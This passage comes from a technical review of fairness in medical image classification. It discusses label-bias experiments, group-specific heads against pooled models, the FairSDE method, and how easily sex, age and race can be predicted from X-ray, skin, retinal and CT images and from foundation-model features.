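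The results broadly fit. In the five combinations where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, neither group lost a significant amount of accuracy. Above 0.9, the affected group lost more as separability rose, and the other group mostly kept its accuracy. The clearest exception was sex on MIMIC-CXR, the most separable combination. The researchers had altered only the women's labels, but accuracy also fell significantly for men. Jones and colleagues believe that the network learned a separate mapping for each sex, which left fewer patients to learn each one from. If so, a pooled model that splits itself loses the same benefit of shared data as a deliberate split. They did not test this explanation, and the women's altered labels may also have affected what the model learned about men.

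All six combinations above 0.9 involve chest X-rays, and all five below it involve photographs of skin or the retina. The type of image and the size of the dataset could also account for part of the difference. In PAPILA, a collection of retinal images and the smallest dataset, accuracy rose after the relabelling, though not significantly.

After training, Jones and colleagues tested how well the group could be predicted from the disease networks' features. In networks trained on altered labels, the group was easier to predict from the features when it was easier to predict from the images. They found no significant association in networks trained on the original labels. This difference supports the idea that networks retain group information during training when it helps to predict the labels.

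Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, found a similar effect in networks that outline objects. Using face photographs, they shrank the training outlines for a growing share of the women and left the men's unchanged. As that share went from zero to 100%, the distance between the average feature vectors of men and women rose from 7.5 to 19.0. The images did not change, so the labels caused the increase. A high probe score can therefore be a sign that the pooled network has already learned a group-specific rule, including one that copies errors in the labels.

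Parikh and colleagues then used the recorded attribute to correct the problem. They supplied each person's group during training and, at test time, had the network outline everyone as if they belonged to the group with reliable labels. When all the women's outlines had been shrunk, this reduced the gap in accuracy between men and women from 21.0 points to 8.9. The total-probability argument doesn't cover this use of the attribute, because it treats the training labels as the target. A recorded attribute can help correct one group's labels even if the group is perfectly readable.

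### Group size and the limits of self-splitting

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, examined how group size affects this behaviour. They trained ResNet-18 to classify about 192,000 mammograms as showing dense or non-dense breast tissue. They grouped the images by scanner maker, with 89% from Hologic, 8% from GE and 3% from Fujifilm. A network could identify the maker perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less dense of the two "dense" categories as non-dense.

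The table shows the true positive rate for each maker's images. The researchers used one threshold for everyone, which they set with unaltered labels to give an overall false positive rate of 10%.

| Group with altered labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.923 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
| Fujifilm | 0.750 | 0.907 | 0.914 |
| GE | 0.941 | 0.780 | 0.914 |
| Hologic | 0.938 | 0.943 | 0.898 |

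When the altered labels belonged to a small group, the damage stayed almost entirely within that group, as it should if the network splits itself by group. When they belonged to Hologic, the majority group, the features for dense tissue shifted towards the non-dense side in all three groups. An ideal pooled model could recognise GE and Fujifilm images with certainty, so it would have left those groups unaffected. The trained network applied the Hologic rule, at least in part, to all three. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the altered labels were so frequent that the network associated them with the whole dataset.

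The true positive rates in the bottom row don't show this shift because the shared threshold also moved. GE's false positive rate rose from 17.0% to 22.8%. When the researchers also set the threshold with altered labels, true positive rates fell to 0.518 for Hologic, 0.828 for GE and 0.844 for Fujifilm.

For comparison, they divided the images at random into three groups that no network could tell apart. Altering the labels of one group had nearly the same effect on all three. Their true positive rates stayed at about 0.91 when the threshold was set using unaltered labels and fell to about 0.83 when it was set using altered labels.

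The groups in this result were scanner makers, and a scanner may leave a more obvious mark on an image than a patient's age or race does. The researchers also examined only the main direction of variation in the features. Still, the Hologic result is a counterexample to the strict form of the redundancy argument, because the groups were fully readable but the network did not keep their rules separate. This case also matters most for minorities, who usually share a dataset with a much larger group.

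The relabelling experiments give little evidence that a pooled network would learn by itself to order patients differently in different groups. Jones and colleagues scaled every probability in a group by 0.75, which left the order of patients within that group unchanged, so the network only had to learn to give the group lower scores. Separate models can help more when groups need different orderings, as they might in HAM10000, where the AUC is lower in one age group.

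### Intercepts and slopes

Wang and colleagues use logistic regression to distinguish two ways of treating groups differently. A model that takes the group *a* as an extra input computes the score *w*·*x* + *w*₀*a*. The slopes *w* on the features *x* are the same for everyone, and the group changes only the intercept. Separate models compute *w*ₐ·*x*, so each group has its own slopes.

A linear head on features that reveal the group can do the same job as a group threshold. If some direction in the feature space indicates age, the head can put weight on that direction and so raise or lower the scores of all older patients together. But the head can't put more weight on another feature for older patients only, because it would have to multiply the age signal by that feature, which a linear head can't do.

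A made-up example shows how this affects the ranking. Suppose that two features, colour and border, predict whether a mole is malignant. The right score is 2 × colour + 1 × border for younger patients and 1 × colour + 2 × border for older patients. A shared head might use the average, 1.5 × colour + 1.5 × border. If one older patient has a colour value of 2 and a border value of 0, and another has values of 0 and 1.5, the shared head gives them scores of 3 and 2.25, while the right scores are 2 and 3. The shared head ranks the two patients in the wrong order, and adding a constant for older patients doesn't correct this, because it shifts both scores equally.

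The strength of the redundancy argument therefore depends on how much of the network developers plan to split. It is strong for group thresholds, because a linear head can produce nearly the same effect if the group is easy to read. Group heads on a fixed backbone can still improve performance even if a probe reads the group with an AUC of 1, so the argument is weak there. For group networks, its strength depends on the backbone, which has nonlinear layers and could compute a feature that combines age with border. A separability score can't show whether ordinary training produces such features, or how well it does so for a minority.

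*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that readable groups make splitting redundant. Training tends to settle on simple features that serve the majority, and these may conflict with the features that a minority needs. If they do, any single head leaves the worst-served group with a higher loss than separate heads could achieve. A single classifier could in principle serve both groups by relying on the true causes of the label, but training may not find it. The gain from separate heads also depends on how reliably the method sends each case to the right head and how well each head learns from its share of the data.

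The groups in that work come from the data, not from patient records. Similarly, *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* proves that groups inferred from the features can do at least as well as the recorded ones, by the method's own measure of fairness without harm. The recorded attribute may therefore add no information even when splitting improves the predictions by making up for the rigidity of a linear head. Under ideal conditions, the total-probability argument establishes that the attribute is redundant, but it does not establish that splitting is.

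### Small groups and average loss

The pooled optimum in the total-probability formula minimises average loss. If the group can be determined with certainty from every image, the pooled model also gives each group its own best prediction. Otherwise, the weights P(*a* | *x*) depend on how common each group is. Suppose that an image is equally typical of two groups but means a 20% chance of disease in one and a 60% chance in the other. If the groups are the same size, the pooled prediction is 40%. If the second group makes up only 7% of patients, as Black patients do in CheXpert, the pooled prediction is 23%, much closer to the majority's figure than to the minority's.

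For the same reason, the information bound can make a large gain for a small group look negligible. If a group with 7% of patients gains 0.14 bits per patient and nobody else gains anything, the average gain is about 0.01 bits. Wang and colleagues make a related point about their absolute loss. The average benefit of splitting cannot exceed the minority's share of patients multiplied by the average disagreement in that group. With a share of 7% and a disagreement of 0.4, the average benefit is at most 0.028. Yet if the two groups have identical feature distributions, the pooled model will follow the majority's labelling function, and a separate model would cut the minority's loss by 0.4.

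Their main measure avoids this problem, but it compares separate models with a single model tuned for the worst-off group. Hospitals usually have an ordinary pooled model, which may serve that group considerably worse. Splitting could therefore help that group by more than the benefit Wang and colleagues define, although developers could get part of that improvement by giving the group more weight when training a pooled model.

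## The argument that ordinary features mix the groups

Tan and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that image features often mix the groups, so they expect group-specific heads and abstention to work poorly. Their method, FairSDE (fair selective demographic experts), trains the backbone to separate the groups' features and gives each group its own head.

### Why mixed features might defeat group heads

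Suppose pooled training produces features in which malignant moles look much the same in older and younger patients, and so do benign ones. The best line between malignant and benign is then the same for both groups. Two separate heads, each trained on only one group's data, will probably place that line less accurately than a shared head trained on all the data. Tan and colleagues give this reason for expecting plain group heads to do worse than a pooled model when the groups have similar distributions.

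Training a separate head for each group can leave each head with much less data. By Jones and colleagues' counts for HAM10000, a training set with 80% of the images has about 2,240 from patients aged 60 or over, of which about 600 show malignant lesions. A separate head for these patients must learn 1,026 weights from those images. Separate heads also can't recover anything the shared backbone has discarded, so there is a case for changing the features themselves.

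However, overlapping features alone don't show that group heads are pointless, because the link between features and diagnosis must also be the same across groups. According to the theory of Wang and colleagues, splitting helps most when the groups have similar features but need different diagnoses.

### How FairSDE pulls the groups apart

FairSDE uses one backbone for all patients and adds three losses to the ordinary diagnostic loss. The feature vector of patient *i* is *zᵢ*, the patient's group is *aᵢ* and the diagnosis is *yᵢ*.

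The first loss comes from a discriminator, a small classifier that predicts the group from the features:

L_disc = −Σᵢ log D(*zᵢ*, *aᵢ*),

where D(*z*, *a*) is the probability that the discriminator gives to group *a*. Training adjusts both the discriminator and the backbone to lower this loss, so the backbone learns features from which the group is easy to predict. Adversarial methods for fairness use a discriminator in the opposite way. They train the backbone to raise the discriminator's loss, which hides the group.

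The next loss uses what Tan and colleagues call virtual centres. For every combination of group and diagnosis, the method learns a vector V(*a*, *y*) that stands for the average features of those patients. Two age groups and two diagnoses give four centres, one of which represents older patients with malignant lesions. The method measures closeness with the cosine similarity *d*, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The loss is

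L_virt = −Σᵢ Σₐ log [exp *d*(V(*a*, *yᵢ*), *zᵢ*) / Σᵧ exp *d*(V(*a*, *y*), *zᵢ*)].

The loss falls as a patient's features move towards the centres for the right diagnosis and away from those for the wrong one. As written, the formula includes the centres of every group, not only the patient's own, so the loss separates the diagnoses but does little to separate the groups.

The diversity loss is meant to produce one tight cluster for each combination of group and diagnosis. For each patient, the method randomly picks a similar patient *zᵢ*′, who has the same group and diagnosis, and a contrasting patient *zᵢ*⁻. The loss is

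L_div = −Σᵢ log {[exp(*zᵢ* · *zᵢ*′) + exp *d*(V(*aᵢ*, *yᵢ*), *zᵢ*)] / [exp(*zᵢ* · *zᵢ*⁻) + Σ exp *d*(V(*a*, *y*), *zᵢ*)]},

where the last sum covers contrasting centres. Training therefore moves each patient towards the similar patient and the matching centre, and away from the contrasting patient and centres. Tan and colleagues describe the contrast as a different diagnosis or group, but their formula and algorithm appear to require both to differ. On that reading, the loss pushes older patients with malignant lesions away from younger patients with benign ones, but not directly away from younger patients with malignant ones. Keeping those two apart would be mainly the discriminator's job.

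Each group also has its own linear head, which learns only from that group's patients. All the parts train at the same time. The backbone minimises

L + λ₁L_disc + λ₂L_virt + λ₃L_div,

where L is the diagnostic loss of the group heads and the three λ values, tuned for each dataset, lie between 0.01 and 1. The heads minimise L alone.

All groups in FairSDE share the same backbone, although Tan and colleagues describe the result as a separate representation for each group. FairSDE therefore falls between giving each group its own head and giving each group its own network.

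If features that reveal the group help a group head, they must do so indirectly. A head for older patients receives only older patients' images, so a feature that marks old age has nearly the same value for all of them and can't change their ranking. An indirect benefit could arise if the backbone keeps more detail about older skin once it no longer has to place both groups' malignant lesions in the same region.

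### Choosing between the expert and the pooled model

Tan and colleagues use "expert" to mean the FairSDE backbone combined with one group's head. An expert can still do worse than an ordinary pooled model, especially for a small group. They therefore train a pooled model too, and choose between the two for each group by comparing them on validation patients held out from training.

The greedy rule assigns each group whichever of the two models performs better for it, so the worst-served group also gets the best result available.

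The other rule uses integer programming, a way of finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, to shrink the gap between groups. Let *vₐ* be 1 if group *a* gets its expert and 0 if it gets the pooled model. Let αₐ be the resulting accuracy and *pₐ* the group's share of patients. The rule minimises

Δ − λ Σₐ *pₐ*αₐ

subject to αₐ ≥ αₐ(pooled) for every group and Δ ≥ αₐ − αᵦ for every pair of groups. Here Δ is the largest gap in accuracy, and λ sets how much overall accuracy counts. The first constraint is the no-harm condition. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the pooled model satisfies it. With two groups there are only four combinations to compare.

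The two rules can select different models. Harvard-GF is a collection of eye scans from 3,300 people, about half of whom have glaucoma. In one run on this dataset, the pooled model had AUCs of 80.45% and 82.02% for the two sexes, and the experts had 82.17% and 83.13%. The greedy rule selected both experts. The integer program selected the expert for the first group only, because this cut the AUC gap between the sexes to 0.15 points. The second group missed a gain of 1.11 points that would not have lowered the first group's AUC. This satisfies the no-harm condition, which only compares each group with the pooled model, but it fits poorly with beneficence, which Tan and colleagues also cite.

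The no-harm constraint also applies only to the validation patients, of whom Harvard-GF has 300. In another run, the greedy rule gave one sex an expert that scored 83.66% on the test patients, below the pooled model's 83.80%. In the remaining run, it kept the pooled model for one sex although the expert would have scored 0.4 points higher. Tan and colleagues warn that the selection may fail if new patients differ from the validation patients. These small errors suggest that the selection can also fail by chance.

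### Results on medical images and faces

Tan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) and repeated each experiment three times. The medical datasets were HAM10000, Harvard-GF and a subset of MIMIC-CXR with 51,450 chest X-rays. The model predicts the label "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR and detects glaucoma on Harvard-GF from maps of retinal nerve fibre layer thickness.

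They also used two collections of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace. For the plain group heads, they gave each group its own linear classifier on the pooled model's features.

The table shows the overall AUC in percent, with the worst-served group's AUC in brackets. When the two rules gave different results for FairSDE, the overall figure is from the greedy rule.

| Dataset and attribute | Pooled model | Plain group heads | FairSDE |
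|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000, sex | 84.07 (82.78) | 83.60 (82.20) | 84.75 (83.48) |
| HAM10000, age | 84.10 (75.13) | 83.91 (73.73) | 84.62 (76.03) |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 82.28 (81.53) | 82.27 (81.62) | 82.60 (81.92) |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 82.28 (81.70) | 82.32 (81.89) | 82.44 (82.17) |
| Harvard-GF, sex | 81.60 (80.54) | 84.44 (84.21) | 82.31 (81.20) |
| Harvard-GF, race | 82.59 (78.13) | 84.81 (80.44) | 82.83 (78.61) |

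FairSDE was the only method in the comparison to beat the pooled model in every row, both overall and for the worst-served group. The overall gains were small, from 0.16 to 0.71 points. On HAM10000, the worse-served age group gained 0.9 points while the other stayed at about 88.2%, so most of the 13-point gap remained. On faces, where Tan and colleagues measured accuracy, the gains ranged from 0.35 to 2.52 points.

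The published row for sex on Harvard-GF combines results from two versions of the method. The overall AUC of 82.31% comes from the greedy rule, but the gap of 1.81 points comes from the integer program. With the greedy rule, the gap was 2.34 points, almost the same as the pooled model's 2.36.

Plain group heads did much better than FairSDE on Harvard-GF. Their overall AUC was about two points higher for both sex and race, and the worst-served group gained 3.0 points when patients were grouped by sex and 1.8 when they were grouped by race. The gap between the best- and worst-served races widened from 6.58 points under the pooled model to 7.17, because another race gained more than the worst-served one. On MIMIC-CXR, plain heads made almost no difference. On HAM10000, they lowered the overall AUC slightly, and the worse-served age group lost 1.4 points. On faces, they lowered overall accuracy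 in three of four tests, by between 0.05 and 2.56 points.

The comparison was uneven because FairSDE could fall back on the pooled model and the plain heads could not. Tan and colleagues left out the preference guarantees that Ustun and colleagues attach to separate classifiers, and acknowledge that a no-harm rule would have kept the pooled model for everyone on HAM10000. The results are therefore evidence that plain heads bring no benefit on HAM10000, but they don't show that a hospital would harm anyone by training such heads and checking each group before use.

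### Missing evidence that mixing is the cause

Tan and colleagues illustrate the mixing with t-SNE, which compresses feature vectors into two dimensions for plotting. Their plots use UTKFace, a dataset of face photographs, with sex as the label to predict and white and non-white people as the groups. The pooled model's features overlap heavily, while FairSDE's form clear clusters. But the images aren't medical, and a two-dimensional plot can hide group information that a probe would find. Even if the overlap is real, plain group heads still helped the worse-served racial group on this dataset, raising its accuracy from 80.04% to 80.52%, although overall accuracy fell by 0.26 points.

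In the appendix, Tan and colleagues report how accurately the discriminator identifies the group in each medical imaging dataset, but they measure this on features that FairSDE has trained to reveal the group. They give no such figure for the pooled model's features, which their claim is about, so the claim remains untested for medical images.

The discriminator results include evidence against the claim. Tan and colleagues say that the groups were separable in most datasets, but that perfect separation would be difficult on some, such as Harvard-GF, because of the nature of the images. Yet plain heads worked best on Harvard-GF, where they should have performed badly if poor separability makes group heads fail.

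Tan and colleagues also removed parts of FairSDE one at a time, and the results help to show whether its gains come from features that reveal the patient's group. On MIMIC-CXR with sex as the attribute, removing the discriminator lowered the overall AUC only from 82.60% to 82.46%, and slightly raised the worst-served group's AUC, from 81.92% to 82.18%. When they kept the discriminator but removed the virtual centres, the overall AUC fell to the pooled model's 82.28%, because the selection rule rejected the experts. Training the features to reveal sex therefore didn't improve diagnosis on its own. The centres seem to matter more, but they represent both diagnosis and group, so this test doesn't show which of the two produces the gain.

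Another method in the comparison suggests that the gain on X-rays may come from clustering by diagnosis. FSCL+ groups patients by diagnosis while removing information about the sensitive attribute, so it treats group information in the opposite way to FairSDE. On MIMIC-CXR it reached an overall AUC of 82.67% in the sex experiment and 82.66% in the race experiment, slightly above FairSDE in both. On HAM10000, however, its overall AUC was two to three points below the pooled model's, so clustering by diagnosis doesn't explain the results on skin images.

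Tan and colleagues extend their claim to abstention, but none of the eight models they compared with FairSDE abstains. Their experiments therefore provide no evidence about abstention methods, including the one Yin and colleagues published in 2024.

### Group imbalance and the gains on Harvard-GF

Tan and colleagues attribute the failure of plain heads to unequal group sizes, not mixed features. They note that plain heads do well on Harvard-GF, which has equal numbers from three racial groups and nearly equal numbers of men and women. They argue that the heads struggle to learn what is specific to each group on datasets with less balanced groups.

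This can't explain the results for sex. *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that 54.9% of the people in it are women. In HAM10000, Jones and colleagues count 54.2% of the images as coming from men. The two datasets are almost equally balanced, but plain heads gained 2.84 points on one and lost 0.47 on the other. Plain heads also lost nothing on race in MIMIC-CXR, the least balanced of the six cases, with about 77% of images from White patients in the version that Jones and colleagues used.

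The amount of data doesn't explain the results either. Harvard-GF has only 2,100 training images, so each sex's head trained on roughly 1,000 and each race's on about 700. If splitting does harm mainly by leaving each head with less data, it should have done more harm on Harvard-GF than on HAM10000, which has about 8,000 training images.

A weak pooled model is a more likely explanation for the gains. Luo and colleagues trained their own networks on Harvard-GF without any adjustment for group, using the same numbers of training and test patients. Averaged over five runs, these networks reached an AUC of 84.97% in the race experiments and 85.05% in the sex experiments. The plain heads of Tan and colleagues reached 84.81% and 84.44%, so the gains only brought them to about the level of an ordinary pooled model from another laboratory. Training new heads on the finished features may have corrected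 a poorly fitted classifier, in which case a new shared head would have helped as much. Tan and colleagues do not report testing a new shared head. The two teams may have used different networks and training settings, so this explanation remains uncertain.

Tan and colleagues' pooled results on Harvard-GF also vary. The pooled model doesn't use the sensitive attribute, so its overall AUC should be the same whether the researchers compare sexes or races, but they report 81.60% for one comparison and 82.59% for the other. This 0.99-point difference is larger than either of FairSDE's gains on the dataset, 0.71 and 0.24 points.

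Results for another group-specific method depended even more on who ran the experiment. Luo and colleagues proposed fair identity normalization, which learns a mean μₐ and a standard deviation σₐ for every feature in each group. The method subtracts the group's mean from each feature and divides by the group's standard deviation before passing the features to the shared head. Dividing a feature by σₐ has the same effect as dividing its weight in the head by σₐ, so the method amounts to a restricted group head. It can change how much a feature counts in each group, but it can't reverse the direction of the feature's effect.

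In Luo and colleagues' race experiment, the split model raised the overall AUC from 84.97% to 86.12%. The AUC for Black patients, the worst-served group, rose by 2.7 points, while the AUCs for Asian and White patients changed by at most 0.02 points. When Tan and colleagues ran the method on the same dataset, the overall AUC fell from 82.59% to 82.23%, and the worst-served group lost 1.6 points. One implementation of a split model is therefore weak evidence about splitting in general.

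### Comparison with measured separability

Jones and colleagues suggested in 2023 that future work could examine whether separability helps explain why bias-reduction methods fail. The table combines their measurements with the results of Tan and colleagues as a rough first check, which neither paper makes. It lists the AUC for predicting the group from the image, and the change in diagnostic AUC, in percentage points, when plain group heads replace the pooled head.

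| Dataset and attribute | AUC for predicting the group | Change overall | Change for worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.986 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.951 | +0.04 | +0.19 |
| HAM10000, age | 0.803 | −0.19 | −1.40 |
| HAM10000, sex | 0.723 | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Harvard-GF, sex | Not measured | +2.84 | +3.67 |
| Harvard-GF, race | Not measured | +2.22 | +2.31 |

Splitting changed almost nothing where the groups are easy to identify from the features, as the redundancy argument predicts. It did slight harm where they are harder to identify, which fits the claim of Tan and colleagues. The first four rows could therefore support both pessimistic arguments, each for a different type of image.

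But these four rows come from only two datasets, which differ in much more than separability. MIMIC-CXR contains X-rays and is about five times as large as the other dataset, which contains skin photographs. Splitting may have done no harm on MIMIC-CXR because each group still had plenty of data. The separability figures also describe the images rather than the pooled features of Tan and colleagues, which may contain less information about the group.

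The changes on HAM10000 are also hard to distinguish from chance. The loss of 1.40 points in the worse-served age group is large compared with the variation between runs (below 0.2 points), but the test set has only about 1,000 images. If the worse-served patients are the older ones, their AUC depends on roughly 75 malignant lesions and has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Testing both models on the same images reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them, but that uncertainty could still be as large as the loss.

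Results on Harvard-GF could be more informative, but Jones and colleagues did not include it. The nearest match in their study is PAPILA, a set of 420 retinal photographs for detecting glaucoma, from which they could predict sex with an AUC of only 0.642. If sex is just as hard to predict from the thickness maps in Harvard-GF, then splitting helped most where the groups were most mixed. This would contradict Tan and colleagues and fit the theory of Wang and colleagues, provided that the gain came from the split and not from retraining the head.

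## How well groups can be read from medical images and their features

Tan and colleagues argue that ordinary image features mix the groups, but they did not measure this on medical images. Other researchers have, and their scores range from barely above chance to almost perfect, partly because they measured three different things.

Researchers can train a whole network to predict the group from the pixels, which measures what group information can be read from the image. They can also train a probe on a diagnostic model's features, which measures how much of that information the model retains. Others train probes on the features of foundation models, which are large networks trained on many images for general use, not for one particular diagnosis.

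The relevant score depends on how much of the model developers plan to split by group. The score for the image applies to a group network, which learns from the pixels, while the probe's score applies to a group head, which receives only the backbone's features. Features can't contain more information about the group than the image does, but a probe can still score higher than a network trained on the images, because a network that learns from a few hundred images can miss some of that information.

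### Networks trained to predict the group

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists widely assumed nobody could do. They treat race as a social, political and legal category. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Performance held up on images from datasets the networks had not trained on.

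One earlier result seemed to conflict with this. Jabbour's team predicted attributes such as race from the chest X-rays of 1,296 patients with an AUC of only about 0.66. But according to Gichoya and colleagues, that team trained a network on other data and then adjusted only its final layers. This is closer to a probe than to a network trained from the pixels, so the two results may measure different things.

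Jones and colleagues extended the measurement to more attributes and types of image. For each of eleven combinations, they trained ten networks to predict the group and tested them on unseen images. The last column shows the standard deviation across the ten networks.

| Attribute | Dataset | Images | Groups | AUC | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | PAPILA | Retina | Male, female | 0.642 | 0.057 |
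| Sex | HAM10000 | Skin | Male, female | 0.723 | 0.015 |
| Age | HAM10000 | Skin | Under 60, 60 or over | 0.803 | 0.020 |
| Age | PAPILA | Retina | Under 60, 60 or over | 0.812 | 0.046 |
| Skin type | Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | I–III, IV–VI | 0.891 | 0.010 |
| Age | CheXpert | Chest X-ray | Under 60, 60 or over | 0.920 | 0.003 |
| Age | MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | Under 60, 60 or over | 0.930 | 0.002 |
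| Race | CheXpert | Chest X-ray | White, non-White | 0.936 | 0.005 |
| Race | MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | White, non-White | 0.951 | 0.004 |
| Sex | CheXpert | Chest X-ray | Male, female | 0.980 | 0.020 |
| Sex | MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | Male, female | 0.986 | 0.008 |

How easily an attribute can be read depends on the type of image. Sex is easier to read than age or race on chest X-rays, but harder than age on photographs of the skin and retina.

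The two X-ray collections each contain more than 100,000 images, while HAM10000 has about 10,000 and PAPILA has 420. The low score on PAPILA may reflect the small dataset rather than a lack of information in the retina, because Glocker and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks predicted sex accurately from retinal photographs. The score is still a fair guide to what a pooled model with equally little data could learn about sex.

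For skin lesions, the scores partly support Tan and colleagues. AUCs of 0.72 and 0.80 mean the groups overlap a lot, even before a diagnostic network discards any information.

### What disease models retain

Gichoya and colleagues found that a probe could predict race from the features of networks trained to detect disease, even when race and disease were only weakly related. They took this as a sign that diagnostic models risk relying on race. Glocker and colleagues repeated the test on CheXpert and added backbones that could not have learned about race from medical images. One was trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and another had random weights and no training. The table shows the AUC of a probe that separates each racial group from the others.

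| Backbone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Backbones trained on disease scored almost the same as those trained on everyday photographs. Even the untrained backbone scored well above chance, because a random transformation of an image still preserves some of its content. The 0.78 for Black patients is therefore better compared with the untrained backbone's 0.67 than with the chance level of 0.5. The pattern for sex was similar, with AUCs above 0.90 for the ImageNet backbone and for disease backbones trained on all patients or on men only. These features seem to reveal the group because they describe the image in detail, not because disease training made the network detect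 it.

Disease features still contain much less information about race than the X-ray does. Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its AUC was about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex than that of probes on the disease model, and its AUC for disease was almost the same as the disease model's. The feature vector could therefore hold more information about sex and race than it did after ordinary disease training.

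This difference affects how much a group head could gain. In the earlier example based on the formula of Wang and colleagues, where the labelling functions of two groups differ by 0.4 for every image, splitting could gain 0.05 at an AUC of 0.95 and 0.12 at an AUC of 0.78. So if a linear probe recovers most of the information about race in the features, an estimate based on how well race can be read from the X-ray itself would be too low for what a group head might add.

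For disease networks trained on the original labels, Jones and colleagues found no significant association between how well the images reveal the group and how well the features do. They conclude that these networks don't appear to exploit the sensitive attribute. The features can still contain it, though. Glocker and colleagues also trained their disease model on ordinary labels, and a probe predicted sex from its features with an AUC above 0.90. Jones and colleagues also tested only eleven combinations, so they could have missed a moderate association. Their finding does mean that a disease model's features can't be assumed to reveal the group just because the images do.

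### Probes on foundation models

Many developers now train only a head on features from a foundation model, rather than training their own backbone. The group information in those features is therefore directly relevant to group-specific heads.

Askari and Golnari trained linear probes on features from three pretrained models for 15,000 patients from CheXpert, and from two of the three for 15,000 patients from another public collection, NIH ChestX-ray14. BiomedCLIP was trained on medical images paired with text, DINOv2 on everyday images, and RAD-DINO on X-rays. Each probe used the average features of a patient's images and was tested only on patients it had not been trained on.

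Two studies examined models that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, probed one such model, CheXzero, on 480 MIMIC-CXR X-rays selected to balance sex, age and race. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* compared six such models, including CheXzero, and used both linear probes and small neural networks.

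Among studies of three-dimensional scans, *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (Zheng, 2024) tested features from CT, and *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on brain scans. Values in the table are AUCs unless otherwise stated.

| Features and images | Sex | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
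| BiomedCLIP, CheXpert | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2, CheXpert | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| RAD-DINO, CheXpert | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| BiomedCLIP, NIH | 0.94 | – | 0.72 |
| RAD-DINO, NIH | 1.00 | – | 0.87 |
| CheXzero, 480 MIMIC-CXR images | 0.92 | 0.78 (Black) | 0.94 (18–40) |
| Six image–text models, linear probe | 0.59–0.98 | 0.45–0.82 | 0.65–0.87 |
| Six image–text models, small neural network | 0.86–0.97 | 0.67–0.80 | 0.77–0.84 |
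| CT foundation model | 0.998 | 0.878 | Typical error 3.8 years |
| Five brain MRI models | 0.68–0.95 (balanced accuracy) | – | – |

On chest X-rays, the best features reveal sex almost perfectly, so the claim that ordinary features mix the groups is wrong for sex. Race is harder to read. On CheXpert, a network trained on the pixels separates White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.936, but none of Askari and Golnari's three probes exceeds 0.78. They averaged the scores of several racial groups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is about as large as the one Glocker and colleagues found for disease models.

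RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert images, so Askari and Golnari treat its CheXpert scores as an upper bound. DINOv2 was trained on everyday images and still reaches 0.98 for sex, so a high score doesn't require this kind of overlap.

To compare the probe with people, Yang and colleagues asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, to judge the sex, age and race of the patients in the same 480 X-rays. The radiologists did fairly well on sex and much less well on age, and their guesses about race were only slightly better than chance. The probe learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no practice at the task, so the comparison doesn't show whether they could learn to do it.

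Probe scores for the same model can also differ between studies, as they do for CheXzero. With a linear probe on MIMIC-CXR images, Yang and colleagues read sex from CheXzero's features with an AUC of 0.92, but the comparison of six models reports only 0.75. A small neural network on the same features reached 0.93. The two linear probes may have used different layers or different amounts of training data, or one may have fitted the data poorly.

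The choice of model matters a lot for brain scans, where balanced accuracy for predicting sex ranged from 0.68 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for men and the accuracy for women, so chance is 0.5. Under the bell-curve assumption, this range corresponds to AUCs of about 0.74 to 0.99. The lowest scores came from AnatCL, which uses maps of grey matter warped to a common template. Warping may remove differences in brain size that help to reveal sex, but Bajar and colleagues did not test that explanation. One of the two datasets contains only 69 people, so scores on it could be off by several points.

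A probe can also have a high AUC and still recognize a small group poorly. Zheng found an AUC of 0.878 for race on CT scans but very low accuracy for Black and Asian patients. AUC measures only how well the probe ranks patients, while accuracy depends on the probability it gives each group, which partly reflects how common the group is. If a group makes up 7% of patients and the bell-curve assumption holds, an ideal classifier with an AUC of 0.878 gives only about 23% of the group's members a probability above one half of belonging to it. At an AUC of 0.95, that share rises to only about 52%.

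These probabilities are the weights in the total-probability formula, so a pooled model can treat a patient mostly as a member of the majority even when the AUC is high. The earlier conversion from AUC to accuracy hides this problem because it assumes equal group sizes.

### What may carry the signal

Anatomy is an obvious source of information about sex and age. The heart, for instance, changes with age and differs between men and women in ways that ultrasound can measure. Nobody has found an equally clear explanation for why race can be read from images.

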